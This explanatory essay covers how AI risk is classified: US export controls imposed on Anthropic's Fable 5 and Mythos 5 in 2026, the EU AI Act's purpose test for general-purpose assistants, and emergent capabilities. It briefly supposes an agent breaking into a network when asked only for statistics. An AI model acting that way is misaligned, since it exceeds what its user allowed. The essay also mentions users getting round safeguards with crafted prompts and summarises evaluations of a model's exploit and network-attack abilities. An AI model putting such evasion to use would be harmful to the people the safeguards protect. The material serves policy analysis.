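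The entry had one parameter, the amount of computation used in training. According to Faegre Drinker, it applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning but not data collection and preparation. It excluded open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

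A model above the limit needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. Miller & Chevalier describe three tiers of recipient countries. Close allies were exempt, most others could expect approval, and countries such as China could expect refusal. BIS also warned American cloud companies to watch for US subsidiaries of foreign firms that paid them to train an advanced model and then wanted to take the weights. The licensing rules and the warning applied regardless of what the developer had designed the model to do.

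Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. According to Miller & Chevalier, the rule and its capability threshold for exporting AI models were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, although BIS was not enforcing them and planned to rescind the rule formally by the end of September.

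### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products based on the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. Shortly afterwards the government learned of a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Its main instruction was that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. In the letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

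According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The department relaxed the order in two stages. A second letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation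 of "the diversion risks now presented". Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers for a customer that had sued over the order, summarises the final letter. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter did not define either ground for doing so or provide for an appeal.

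### Why lawyers called the order novel

The 12 June letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, a catch-all control that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

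Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used letters of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule. This letter surprised lawyers because of what it controlled and how many people it affected.

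Most importantly, it treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. A person who uses Fable 5 sends it text and gets text back, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and even the diffusion rule had controlled only weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

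Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's strongest reply, which relies on the *deemed export* rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce could argue that giving someone access to a chatbot releases its technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of the chatbot's answers, a method called *distillation*. But the same rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release of technology when the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code one.

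Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests instead that an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs, most of which would be harmless.

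The order's reach was also new. The military intelligence control applies to named countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreigner anywhere, so a Canadian lawyer faced the same restriction as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown considers the concern about foreign intelligence services reasonable, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement.

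Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 act. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so Commerce can make the same argument again.

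### The government's security case

The government had good reason to care who could use these models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards could give a foreign intelligence service the abilities that Anthropic had restricted to trusted partners. A letter could take effect the same evening, while a general rule would normally take months of notice and public comment.

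Officials also say they tried a milder approach first. Rozenshtein relays former White House AI adviser David Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. In mid-July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler credited such evaluations to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

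Anthropic disputes that there was an emergency. It says the report showed no capabilities that other public models lacked. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic also says the department's own evaluators examined the safeguards in place before and after the order and found both sets extremely strong.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the weakness, and its account of the evaluators' view is second-hand. But the department has not published the evaluation that Kessler cited, so outsiders have only one side's technical evidence. On that evidence, the case for a power to act quickly is much stronger than the case for this worldwide ban. The ban also kept defenders from using Mythos 5 for two weeks and locked out foreign employees whom Anthropic may have needed to help fix the safeguards.

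### The critics' case on authority and predictability

Few of the critics opposed all government power over dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the order followed no such process.

Two Democrats and two Republicans asked for the missing criteria in a letter that the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. They asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the Commerce Department had tested all of them against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had met the separate requirements for interagency consultation and public notice in the section on emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that the order had not gone through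 an interagency review and said that "is informed" letters did not need one.

On 3 August five senators made the economic argument in a letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wrote that customers who can't predict whether an American model will be available next month "will plan around that uncertainty", perhaps by switching to Chinese models. As evidence, they mentioned that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the order. The share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behaviour, but the concern is reasonable. A hospital or bank that builds a service on a single model has to consider that the model could become unavailable in an evening.

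Another objection is that the government had no intermediate option. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has neither a standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. For example, an order could have restricted only cybersecurity tasks while Anthropic repaired the safeguards. Anthropic's eventual fix was roughly similar. It added a filter that blocked more cybersecurity requests but also blocked some ordinary programming work.

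The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues more broadly that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. The June order is a poor example of this, because a model that runs on its developer's servers has a chokepoint, and Anthropic closed it within hours. The difficulty was letting only some people through. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. Even that data would not show what a user plans to do, which is what an end-use control is supposed to depend on.

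Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler described the order as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409. By August, no general export rule had replaced the letters, and the senators were still asking what standards the administration used.

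### What the order was classifying

The department did not classify the models by their intended purpose. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for general use and supplied Mythos 5 for defence, but neither purpose exempted either model from control. The department also did not apply a published parameter. Its only one, the diffusion rule's limit of 10²⁶ operations, would not have applied even if BIS had been enforcing it, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

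The order was a response to what the models could do and to doubts about who might get to use those abilities. The way it ended fits this reading. On 26 June the department released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because it had approved the recipients. It kept Fable 5 restricted for four more days, until it was satisfied with the safeguards and with Anthropic's promises. The underlying model was equally capable throughout. A threshold based on training compute would have put both products in the same class for the whole dispute, so the department could not have used it to decide when to lift the order.

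Considering safeguards and users as well as raw ability is sensible, but only the department knew the limits. Another developer with a similar model could not work out whether it needed a licence, although it could do so for a chip by multiplying two numbers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could settle on technical parameters and publish them in an existing holding category for newly controlled items.

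Those parameters would be harder to write for safeguards than for chips. Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun to draft a scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in safeguards. It has four criteria: how much a weakness lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others could discover the weakness. Such a scale would give governments and developers a common basis for deciding when to act. However, the first criterion gives a low score to any ability that is already widely available, so it has the same problem as a threshold that covers only "state-of-the-art" models.

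## General-purpose models with no fixed purpose

Classifying AI risk by designer intent requires a stated purpose, and some developers don't state one. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. Customers could use it to summarise, translate, classify or answer questions, but OpenAI hadn't designed it specifically for any of these tasks. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that classified systems by their intended purpose.

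### An Act written for narrow software

Boine and Rolnick argue that the Act's drafters had a different kind of software in mind. In 2018 the Commission described AI as systems that act "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve goals, but its 2021 proposal defined AI as software that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". By then, much of the public debate was about statistical tools such as COMPAS, which US judges and probation officers used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend.

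According to Boine and Rolnick, COMPAS is mainly a regression, a formula fitted to past cases, with five or six inputs such as age and number of earlier arrests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The Commission's 2020 White Paper gives this kind of bias as one of its few concrete examples of harm.

A purpose test suits a program like COMPAS, which has one job, so a regulator can tell whom it affects and an engineer knows what to measure. The original Annex III mostly listed similar jobs. Boine and Rolnick list 21 uses from it and judge that 18 help determine someone's access to a critical service or exercise of their rights.

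Boine and Rolnick think the drafters took three beliefs from these tools and wrongly applied them to all AI: that a system is dangerous only in a sensitive setting, that it harms individuals rather than society, and that the harm comes from flawed data. An intent test relies most on the belief about settings, because a list of sensitive uses protects people only if harm stays within those uses. But people use general chatbots in settings nobody designed them for. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter mention lawyers in the United States and South Africa who filed court documents citing cases that a language model had invented. Annex III covers software that assists judicial authorities, which those lawyers were not.

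The draft that Boine and Rolnick examined also limited the tests required of a provider to those necessary for the intended purpose. For a program that sorts CVs, it might be enough to check for bias against protected groups, but an engineer can't tell from this rule which tests are necessary for a model with no particular purpose.

In 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, Boine and Rolnick compared the late additions on general-purpose AI to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Legislators later gave general-purpose models their own chapter but kept intended purpose as the test for high-risk systems, so much of the criticism still applies.

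### How general-purpose models got their own rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI. France proposed articles on it in June 2022, while chairing the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. In a paper for EU lawmakers that year, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 "by itself" was not high-risk, although people could use its capabilities in high-risk cases. The company added that it already had guidelines and limits for "high stakes applications".

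The Council adopted its position in December 2022. According to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the EU had consulted, assessed the impact and adopted a separate act specifying how. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, still objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of the Act's risk-based approach.

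By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text that defined general-purpose systems and *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Parliament wanted developers to look for risks and to test and document their models early on, regardless of the final application. The technology association CCIA Europe (2023) replied in July that the Act should keep focusing on high-risk uses and leave the underlying technologies alone.

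General-purpose AI was one of the most controversial subjects when the EU institutions negotiated the AI Act in autumn 2023. They reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final Act dropped the term "foundation model". It defines general-purpose models separately from general-purpose systems, which use those models and can serve a variety of purposes.

The separate rules for model providers, including the systemic-risk tier, have applied since August 2025 and do not depend on a model's purpose. But a chat assistant is a system, and Article 6 classifies systems by their intended purpose. The compromise therefore left open what a general assistant's intended purpose is.

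### The Commission's draft answer

In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission repeats the AI Act's definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from reasonably foreseeable misuse (paragraph 10). It also tells providers to describe a system's functions and intended use, "leaving no ambiguity" (paragraph 11). A provider that intends its system for several contexts should describe them, so that it is possible to check whether any is high-risk.

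Paragraph 12 concerns general-purpose systems and others with multiple purposes. The European Commission would deem such a system's purpose to include high-risk uses, and therefore treat the system as high-risk, if two conditions hold:

- The provider's materials present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
- The materials "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses".

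The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) of the Act does not name. The Commission adds that a system will be high-risk "in particular" where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or positioning effectively promote them. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

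Under paragraph 13, the provider is the first to assess whether its own brochure is too broad, and national market surveillance authorities supervise that assessment.

Under paragraph 10, a foreseeable use outside the stated purpose is normally misuse, and misuse does not make a system high-risk. Under paragraph 12, a foreseeable use can help to show what the purpose is. The two paragraphs are compatible because the provider's materials take priority. A recruiter who uses the assistant for hiring is misusing it if the brochure consistently rules out recruitment, but not if the brochure promotes the assistant for every use.

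The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As of late November 2026, the Commission had apparently not adopted them. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission still planned to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not mention the guidelines in its account of the Board's 18 November meeting. The Board expects to meet next in early March.

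### BSA's objection

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, set out the industry's objection in September. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues as follows:

1. Under Article 6, whether a system is high-risk depends on its use.
2. The draft deems a general-purpose system's purpose to include high-risk uses wherever they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, unless the provider consistently prevents every one.
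3. A general-purpose system can by nature serve many purposes, and no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use.
4. The draft therefore turns a purpose test into a capability test and erases the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems.

BSA is broadly right about Article 6, although classification there depends on the use the provider intends, not on actual use. BSA is also right that nobody can prevent every high-risk use of a capable assistant by technical means. But its paraphrase of paragraph 12 goes further than the text in two ways.

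The word "wherever" in the draft makes feasible and foreseeable uses a particular case of a rule that applies only when a system is presented broadly and without consistent limits, so feasibility alone does not make a system high-risk. On the word "prevents", the Commission wrote that a provider must limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, and that it should *describe* those limits coherently. A provider can do this even if some customers ignore the limits.

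BSA's conclusion no longer follows once the paraphrase is corrected. A capability test would put two equally capable products in the same class. Under paragraph 12, however, an assistant sold for any task would be high-risk, while an identical one from another company would not be if that company sold it only for drafting and ruled out high-risk uses in all its materials.

BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. That would not achieve its aim, because the rule is in the previous sentence. Deleting the reference to feasibility might even make the rule broader, since nothing else in the paragraph requires a high-risk use to be realistic.

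BSA's practical complaint is stronger. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper concludes that paragraph 12 "effectively creates a presumption" against broadly marketed systems and may set a high bar. The firm notes that many providers advertise their assistants for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which touch areas on the Annex III list. To stay out of the high-risk class, these companies would have to drop some of their marketing as well as edit their terms of service.

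They also can't tell how much editing would be enough. In July, BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asked for examples of contracts and documentation that limit high-risk uses "consistently". The request is reasonable because paragraph 12 contains no examples. But the response also asked the Commission to take acceptable-use policies and contract terms into account, which paragraph 12 already does, provided that the marketing doesn't contradict them. If contract terms can keep a system out of the high-risk class, the draft has not abolished the category of ordinary general-purpose systems.

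### Who is responsible when a product is for everything

BSA also argues that Article 25 already covers this situation, because a customer who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. BSA wants the Commission to treat every high-risk use of a general-purpose system as a change of purpose. It points out that the original provider may not be able to see or control what its customers do.

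DLA Piper describes a similar view, in which the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as the use intended by the *provider*. A user's purpose can replace the provider's only if the user becomes the provider under Article 25, which requires the user to have changed the purpose.

But a customer who buys an assistant advertised for any task and uses it to rank job applicants has arguably not changed its purpose, because "any task" includes ranking applicants. If the product also stays out of the high-risk class because the seller didn't mention recruitment, neither company has a provider's duties. Paragraph 12 would close this gap by making the seller responsible, while BSA's proposal would make the customer responsible.

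Each solution has a drawback. The seller knows how it built the system and can change it, but doesn't know the customer's applicants or how closely a recruiter checks the ranking. The customer knows its own recruitment process but may be unable to inspect the model. Paragraph 12 lets the seller choose. If the seller genuinely rules out recruitment, a customer who uses the system for it anyway has changed the purpose, and Article 25 applies.

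The wording of Article 25 gives BSA some support. It refers to changing the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", that has not been classified as high-risk, so legislators expected some general-purpose systems to be outside the high-risk class when they go on sale. This would rule out a guideline that made all of them high-risk, but not one that exempts those with genuine limits.

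### Dantas's reply and other responses

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Abel Dantas argues that the industry has misrepresented paragraph 12. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission independent expertise on the Act. He published the post before BSA's September paper and was responding to large model providers' version of the argument.

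Dantas argues that providers can limit their models because they already do. For example, ChatGPT's training data covered bomb-making, but OpenAI trained the model not to give instructions. Dantas sees three honest options for a provider: meet the high-risk requirements for the high-risk parts of the system, meet them for the whole system, or build a version that excludes high-risk uses. The draft does not let a provider sell an unrestricted assistant for all uses without meeting the requirements.

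The comparison with bomb-making shows that limits are possible, but limits on ordinary office work are harder to design. A request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable, whereas a request to rank applicants can look like a request to summarise ten documents and put the most relevant first. A filter strict enough to catch the ranking request could stop people from getting help with their own CVs. Users have also got around safeguards with carefully worded prompts, as Gstrein and colleagues note. These difficulties matter less under paragraph 12 than Dantas and BSA imply, because the paragraph requires the limits to be consistent but not necessarily technical.

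Dantas also wants the EU to apply high-risk duties according to what a system is for and, in parallel, systemic-risk duties according to how capable its model is. This fits the Act, which attaches high-risk duties to systems and systemic-risk duties to models, so a company that sells an assistant built on its own model can have both. The systemic-risk duties can't replace the high-risk ones, because a test for dangerous hacking ability doesn't measure whether an assistant ranks job applicants fairly. But Dantas worries that the systemic-risk tier relies too much on providers to report on themselves.

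Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published its own response to paragraph 12. Other business groups shared BSA's concern. When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that they feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose ones. The German chamber of commerce, DIHK, asked for more legal certainty about intended purpose and who is responsible in complex supply chains.

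According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, raised a similar question about responsibility. It noted that a general-purpose model may become high-risk in use even if its provider never intended that, and it wants the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on the provider's responsibilities. On other points it wants stricter rules than the industry does. It warns that human oversight should not take a system out of the high-risk class, because people tend to rely too heavily on its output.

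### Three ways to sell the drafting assistant

The drafting assistant from the opening example shows how much depends on presentation. Suppose its maker considers three versions, all using the same model.

The brochure offers "help with any task in any workplace", and no document excludes any use, so both conditions in paragraph 12 hold. Ranking job applicants and marking exams are also feasible and easy to foresee, which makes this the clearest case for classifying a model as high-risk.

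A provider's brochure might offer a model for any task while its terms of service forbid high-risk uses. If the website shows a high-risk use, such as a recruiter sorting applicants, the disclaimer doesn't help the provider. If the website shows only letters and meeting notes, the answer is less certain. The provider could argue that it promotes no high-risk use. An authority could reply that "any task" includes high-risk uses and that the provider's materials are inconsistent about the limits. The authority has the better argument, since most customers read the brochure and few read the terms, but this is the kind of case for which BSA wanted an example.

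An assistant marketed and designed only for drafting should stay outside the high-risk class. Its documents all describe using it for letters, minutes and summaries, and rule out using it for decisions about people. The assistant also declines to score applicants or rank patients. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the Commission's draft guidance on elections makes a similar exclusion for general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, such as a chatbot that clearly replies that it can't give voting advice.

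The refusals in the third version make the written limits more believable, because an authority can test whether the product behaves as documented. Paragraph 12 does not expressly require these refusals.

### Whether a presumed purpose is still intent

Regulators can classify the "any task" version as high-risk without guessing what its maker privately wanted, because the company offered it for every task, including recruitment. A company's advertising is ordinary evidence of its intent, and relying on it alone is narrower than the FDA's approach, which also lets officials consider a product's design and distribution.

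When a company publishes an assistant with a technical description of a "general-purpose system" and doesn't discuss uses, it is harder to say the company intended it for recruitment. Its silence is weak evidence that it wants recruiters as customers. The Commission would be assigning a purpose by default, which the provider could replace by stating a narrower one. This default makes practical sense because the provider can easily state its purpose, while an authority would struggle to prove what the provider had in mind. Without the default, a company could avoid the strict rules by being vague, while a competitor that honestly named recruitment as a use would have to follow them.

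A model's capability affects which uses the default covers. When models could barely follow a patient's notes, a brochure promising help with "any task" meant little for emergency medicine. A better model makes ranking patients feasible and foreseeable, so the same brochure would cover more high-risk uses. BSA is right that the draft brings capability into the purpose test, but capability only helps to interpret what the provider has written. Paragraph 12 remains an intent test because a provider can still change its product's class by changing the uses it offers the product for.

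The Commission doesn't presume a purpose everywhere. In the election category, the draft excludes general recommender systems that show political content among other things, even though they "have the potential to influence political opinions". Foreseeable influence is therefore not enough to put a system in this category. This may be because the election entry in Annex III describes an aim, influencing a vote, whereas most other entries describe a task, such as evaluating applicants. Offering a system for any task plausibly includes offering it for evaluating applicants, but it doesn't imply that the maker aims to influence votes.

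Engineers also cannot work out from a presumed purpose what to test. If the purpose of the "any task" assistant includes every use in Annex III, its maker would have to show suitable accuracy for marking exams, assessing credit and ranking emergency patients, among other uses. Boine and Rolnick described this difficulty, and paragraph 12 does not remove it. Few companies would attempt all that testing. Most would probably narrow their marketing or seek approval for a few named uses, so the presumption may do more to make providers choose a purpose than to produce assistants that are well tested for every use.

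### The same three products under a consequence test

A regulator who classified the three versions by consequences would consider what could happen in use rather than what the brochure says. That includes misuse, which the table counts as a kind of failure.

| Version of the assistant | Draft paragraph 12 | Consequence test |
|---|---|---|
| For any task | Strict | Strict, if regulators assume the worst credible use |
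| For any task, with a disclaimer | Probably strict | Strict, unless the disclaimer changes what customers do |
| For drafting only, in marketing and design | Light | Depends on how well the limits work and how much harm a drafting error could do |

The two tests largely agree about the first two versions, but for different reasons. The disclaimer fails under paragraph 12 because it contradicts the marketing, and under a consequence test because a wrong ranking harms a patient just as much when the hospital has broken the terms of service. A disclaimer could still help if it persuaded most hospitals not to use the assistant this way, but the regulator would want evidence of that.

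The two approaches can disagree about the third version. Suppose the assistant refuses to rank patients but will summarise their notes "with the most urgent first". Its documents are still consistent, so it probably remains outside the high-risk class under paragraph 12. A consequence-based regulator would treat the limit as broken and put the assistant in the strict class until the maker fixed it. They would disagree more if the maker had limited the assistant only in its marketing, because the model would then rank patients for anyone who asked.

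A consequence test can also find danger within the stated purpose. A hospital might use the assistant to draft letters to patients' family doctors, and a letter with the wrong drug dose could kill someone. Drafting letters is not on the Annex III list, so a purpose test would give this use light oversight unless another law, such as medical device law, applied.

BSA's warning about overreach applies better to a consequence test that assumes the worst credible use. Such a test would put even a small firm's assistant for meeting minutes in the strict class. Under paragraph 12, the firm could avoid that class by describing its product accurately.

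## Capabilities and behaviour the designer did not plan

A provider defines a system's intended purpose before it goes on sale, but people may keep finding new abilities in the underlying model for months afterwards. For example, a small firm can accurately describe what its meeting-minutes assistant is for and still not know everything the assistant can do.

An *emergent capability* is an ability that a model acquires without deliberate training for it. A model can have such an ability and never use it, so regulators also have to consider unplanned behaviour. For example, an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, might break into a computer network when its user only asked for statistics. Testers can look for an ability by giving the model difficult tasks, but behaviour is harder to predict because it depends partly on what the agent comes across while it works.

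### Predictable progress and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that language models improve predictably overall, but that their specific abilities are hard to predict. A model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, so a company can estimate the general gain before paying for a larger model. Particular abilities can appear much more abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80% right. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day.

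Other abilities go unnoticed because nobody has tested for them. To show this, the team asked language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, using the data from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. It was also biased, and when the descriptions mentioned race, it wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups.

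Ganguli and colleagues did not think anyone should use language models to predict reoffending. They chose the task because such a questionable use clearly shows how a harmful ability can appear unnoticed as models grow. Their general model nearly matched a specialised product at a task nobody had built it for. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems intended to help police assess the risk of reoffending, so a company that sold a product like COMPAS to European police would face strict duties. The language model's developer would not, because it did not intend the model for that use. A regulator who classified by consequences would also have missed the ability, unless someone had tested the model on questions about defendants.

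### How scoring can create a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It collects dozens of examples and argues that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from small models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has *L* parts, and a model gets each part right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the researcher gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is

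$$P(\text{whole answer correct}) = p^{L}$$

If an answer has ten parts and earns credit only when all of them are correct, raising the probability *p* of getting each part right from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the score from 0.1% to 11%. Raising *p* to 0.95 brings the score to 60%. The model has improved steadily, but on a graph its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the jump became a smooth curve. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

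This is a good reason to think developers could forecast many abilities by measuring partial progress. It is less reassuring about harm, which is often all or nothing. A burglar who can open only nine of a vault's ten locks gets no money. Better scoring also can't help with an ability that nobody has thought to measure, as was the case in 2022 with predicting reoffending.

Wei's definition is about whether an ability appears suddenly, but an intent test depends on whether the designer planned it. An ability can develop gradually over several generations of models and still not appear in any statement of purpose.

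### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit software flaws, and called these abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Only Anthropic knows exactly what the training contained, but its explanation is plausible, because a programmer who finds a flaw in order to fix it has done much of the work needed to exploit it.

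The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

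The size of the improvement depends on how the attack is scored. Mythos Preview completed clearly more steps on average than a model that already got halfway through the attack, while the best result for completed attacks rose from none to three in ten. The formula above shows roughly how this happens. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, which they were not, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete about 3% of attacks. At 96%, it would complete about 27%. A regulator who tracked the average number of steps could have anticipated the first completed attack, but waiting for that attack would have given little warning.

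The test was also easier than a real attack. The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how well the model would do against good defences. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

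A newer version of the same model did better in May. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six on the company network could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A classification tied to a product's name would not have reflected the change.

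The research group Epoch AI checked Anthropic's announcement, which some people had dismissed as marketing, against about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It judged the model a major advance in *exploit development*, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's own researchers were also most worried about this ability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability was a main reason for not releasing the model generally. Anthropic instead gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

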